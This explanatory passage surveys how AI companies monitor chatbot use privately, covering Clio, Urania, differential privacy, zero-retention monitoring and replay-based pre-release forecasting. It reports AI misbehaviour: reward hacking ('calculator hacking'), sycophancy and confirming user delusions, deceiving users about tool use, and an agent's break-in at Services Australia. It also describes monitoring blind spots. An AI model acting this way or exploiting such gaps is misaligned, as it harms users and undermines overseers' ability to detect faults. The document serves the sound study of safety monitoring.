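Analysts can then browse from broad topics down to narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at about $49.

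A model reads every conversation in the sample. Privacy comes from limiting what staff see to a description of each group of conversations and the group's size.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it matched 84%. People also checked 200 of the model's summaries of real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate.

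In the privacy test, an automated auditor scored the output of each stage for 5,000 real conversations. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the individual summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions. The last result is limited evidence because 5,000 conversations make few clusters. If each cluster held 100 conversations, there would be only 50 descriptions, and finding no private information in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

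Clio's main advantage is that analysts don't have to know what to look for. In one run, they noticed a large cluster in which many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated network producing spam and banned it.

Analysts also used Clio to check Anthropic's existing safety filters. They found that the filters flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

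In these safety investigations, Anthropic skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can link results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells customers that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations, but that describes Clio's use for research, not enforcement.

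### Misbehavior is not a topic

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse. It can also miss behavior that is somewhat more common. Suppose Claude confirms a user's delusion in 70 of 100,000 conversations, and Clio drops clusters smaller than 50. If all 70 conversations are about the same conspiracy, they may form their own cluster. If they are spread evenly over ten subjects, such as physics, religion and neighbors, each subject has only seven. Clio would put the seven about physics in a larger cluster with a title like "discuss physics theories", and an analyst would see nothing wrong.

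Analysts can have the model answer a question about Claude's behavior in each conversation instead of its topic. But Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures cover only topics, and that the original tests did not validate questions about behavior or users' emotions. If an analyst asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the model will find something wrong in nearly all of them, so the question needs an option such as "nothing notable". The model also tends to exaggerate, for example by describing agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy".

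Anthropic advises against using cluster sizes to estimate how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster may grow from one month to the next only because the software grouped the conversations differently. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with fixed categories and using the clusters to learn what each category contains.

OpenAI has also tried to narrow the search by having its models look through past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood worsened, then assess whether ChatGPT's behavior could have been the reason. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. This helps find leads, but if 1% of other conversations contain a violation, only about 2% of those with a worsening mood do. The method would also miss most flattery, because flattery tends to improve people's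 mood.

### Adding noise to a count

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is hard to give a formal guarantee for such detailed descriptions. The usual formal guarantee is differential privacy. It requires that any published result be almost as likely with a given record in the data as without it. For a method M, two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E,

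Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, including someone's record can make a given result at most 2.7 times as likely. An operator provides this guarantee by adding random noise, and it holds no matter what an attacker already knows.

How much accuracy is lost depends heavily on where the operator adds the noise. Suppose a chatbot misbehaved towards 700 of a million users last week, and software on each user's device records whether its owner was one of them. In a method called randomized response, each device sends the true answer with probability 0.731 and the opposite answer with probability 0.269. The first number is 2.7 times the second, so ε is 1. A "yes" is then only weak evidence about any one user, because most of the devices that send it belong to people who were not affected.

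If the chatbot had misbehaved towards nobody, the operator would expect 268,941 yes answers. With 700 affected users, it would expect 269,265, or 324 more. But the total has a standard deviation of about 443, so the operator could not distinguish the two cases. To estimate the number of affected users, the operator subtracts the expected false answers and divides by 0.462 (0.731 − 0.269), which gives a standard error of

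√(1,000,000 × 0.731 × 0.269) / 0.462 ≈ 960 users

The estimate could easily be 1,600, or below zero. The earlier A/B test needed about 571,000 users per group to detect a 20% rise in such a problem. With randomized response, it would need about 750 million per group.

Suppose instead that the devices send true answers and the operator adds noise once, to the total. One person can change the total by only 1, so at the same ε the noise typically changes it by one or two users. The operator would publish a figure such as 699 or 702. The noise is negligible next to labeling errors, which produced 999 false flags per million users in the earlier example.

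The drawback is that the operator holds everyone's true answers before adding the noise, so users have to trust it not to look at the data or lose it. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that future work combine differential privacy with methods such as secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a total without any of them seeing all the inputs.

Regular monitoring also weakens the guarantee, because each new figure reveals a little more about the same people. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up. If the operator wants a total ε of 1 for a year and publishes the count weekly, the typical error grows to about 74 users. If it publishes daily, the error is about 516, which would hide most changes in a group of 700. More sophisticated methods can reduce the error, but the operator still can't publish an unlimited number of figures.

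### What Urania loses

A noisy count works only if the operator already knows what to count. Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to discover and describe patterns, as Clio does, but with differential privacy.

Urania first groups conversations with a clustering method that adds noise to the center of each cluster. It skips clusters whose size, after adding noise, is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200 for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the cluster's description from the top keywords alone. That model never sees the conversations, so it can't reveal what someone wrote even if it doesn't follow its instructions.

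Anthropic has not published Clio's code, so the researchers compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public set of chats. They measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found, and used a language model to judge which tool's summaries were better.

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics found | Urania's summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | 91% | – |
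| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72% | 62% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46% | 65% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27% | 69% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 8% | 64% |

At the highest privacy setting, Urania lost more than nine-tenths of the topics, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues suspect that it systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but their tests can't show which. Urania is most likely to drop small clusters, because the noise it adds to a cluster's size can more easily push a small one below the threshold.

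The language model's preference for Urania's summaries doesn't offset this loss. Each comparison was between two descriptions of the same conversation, so it could favor a clear, general description but couldn't show that a topic had disappeared from the overall results. When the model rated the summaries separately, both tools averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Google has since used Urania to study real requests to its image generator, Nano Banana. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) cites the preference result as evidence of Urania's quality, which is reasonable for a study of popular uses but would not be for a search for rare faults.

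The looser settings keep more topics but guarantee little privacy. Checking cluster sizes and choosing the keyword list each add 1 to the total ε, so the "very low" setting has a total of 17. In theory, one conversation could make a result 24 million times as likely. Even the "high" setting has a total of 5, which allows a factor of about 150. These are worst cases, and real leakage is probably much smaller. But the guarantee covers only a single conversation, so it is weaker for someone who has discussed the same illness in 20.

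Most private methods also publish each attribute separately, according to *SHIP* (2026), a later paper that uses Urania as a baseline. This would have seriously hindered OpenAI in the goblin case, because it could have learned how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins and how many responses used the Nerdy personality, but not that the two occurred together.

### Conversations the company doesn't keep

All these methods require the operator to have the conversations, at least briefly. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after processing a request. Tamkin and colleagues excluded these customers, and all their published results come from individual users rather than businesses. When people download a model and run it on their own machines, its developer normally receives no telemetry.

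Automated checks can still examine each request before the provider discards it, but they miss harms that appear only across several sessions. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question might come from someone defending the company, but the combination could help reveal an attack. The same problem affects accidental harm, such as a chatbot that encourages a false belief a little more each week.

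In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for at least 30 days when they used its most capable models, with no zero-retention option. It expected the decision to be unpopular, and wrote in a risk report that the policy could hurt its business if competitors did not follow. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative. Automated systems look for patterns across sessions while the data stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can decrypt. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem but doesn't see the conversation.

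Anthropic has since moved towards a similar design. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software analyzes the data and sends warnings directly to the customer, whose own staff review them.

These systems may be good at catching misuse, but they are less suited to diagnosing faults. Anthropic found the three faults in Claude Code largely because users sent it specific examples. Under the new designs, the provider gets an example only if the customer chooses to share one. The systems also search for serious problems such as cyberattacks and stolen credentials, so a bug that made a coding agent forgetful would probably trigger no warning.

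A 30-day limit can also be too short for a late diagnosis. OpenAI discovered its agent's break-in at Services Australia by reviewing runs that were about eight weeks old. If those had been a customer's sessions under a 30-day rule, the records would probably have been deleted by then.

NIST's 2026 review lists privacy among the barriers to monitoring, along with cost and a shortage of expertise. Rao and colleagues based the review on three workshops and a literature survey, and divided monitoring into six areas: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. They also identified fragmented logs as a problem. With an agent, for instance, the model's provider may hold the prompts, the customer may hold the files the agent changed, and a third company may hold the record of a tool it used, so none of them has the whole sequence of events, even if each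 logs everything.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Operators can also use stored conversations to find faults in a model before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al.) describes how OpenAI does this. Software removes identifying details from recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A second model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, then runs the same check on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

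This avoids two problems with ordinary tests, because the questions are typical of what users ask and the model has fewer clues that someone is testing it. Unlike an A/B test, it also doesn't expose users to an untried model.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, on kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). The difficult prompts gave the correct direction in 7 (54%), about the same as chance. Although 13 cases is a small sample, the difference is large.

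Replay was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared its predictions with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior and was not significantly better overall. Where a rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay was closer in 8 of 11 cases. This is still useful because operators mainly need warning of large changes, but they don't know in advance which rates will change.

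The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own past conversations. Because the users' questions were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation, such as tools that did not work as they do in ChatGPT. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

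Replay can also reveal new problems. The researchers found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, although they already knew about the problem when they ran the search.

The method is weakest for agents, because an agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original session. The main experiments left out Codex, business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also tested only one reply per conversation. Replay could have detected the flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update if OpenAI had checked for flattery. It would probably have missed the caching bug in Claude Code, which appeared only in resumed sessions.

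### Who should see usage data

Outside researchers usually have to choose between analyses published by AI companies, which answer the companies' own questions, and public collections of chats, which may not represent ordinary use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that offered a third option. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions for Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and received the results for about 250,000 conversations, which they could publish even if the findings embarrassed Anthropic. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves.

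But the groups could not read the conversations, so they had little chance of noticing when Clio misinterpreted a question. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of a million chats, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic, where casual and creative use is less common. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had led the model to answer incorrectly. The academics who studied Facebook's feed in 2020 similarly depended on Meta.

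Wider access also worries people who want stronger privacy. Anthropic says the privacy and civil liberties experts it consulted while developing Clio raised concerns about users' privacy and government access to the data. Publishing only summaries doesn't remove the concern about government access, because a government could demand the stored conversations behind them. As one precaution, Anthropic built Clio without any analysis by location. This makes it harder to single out people in one place, but also harder to find a fault that affects only one country. Facebook found such a fault when its new ranking reduced daily use in India.

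Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster in response. A higher minimum will protect people better but also hide more rare behavior.

Other researchers doubt that such precautions are enough. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that an attacker could sometimes recover private medical details from summaries produced by a local copy of Clio. They argue that the Imperial audit doesn't rule out their attack and that only a formal guarantee would be enough. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but too difficult to be worthwhile. Kairouz helped develop Urania, so he has a professional interest in formal guarantees, but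 the experiment does show that several imperfect protections can fail together.

Outsiders can avoid the privacy problem by replaying public chats instead of private ones. OpenAI tested this by having five of its models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then comparing the rates of misbehavior with those in its own traffic. Williams and colleagues conclude that forecasts based on WildChat are weaker than those based on private data but still informative. Anyone who can pay to run a model can use the method and compare models from several companies on the same conversations. But outsiders still need the companies to publish their own rates to learn how far the results differ from real use.
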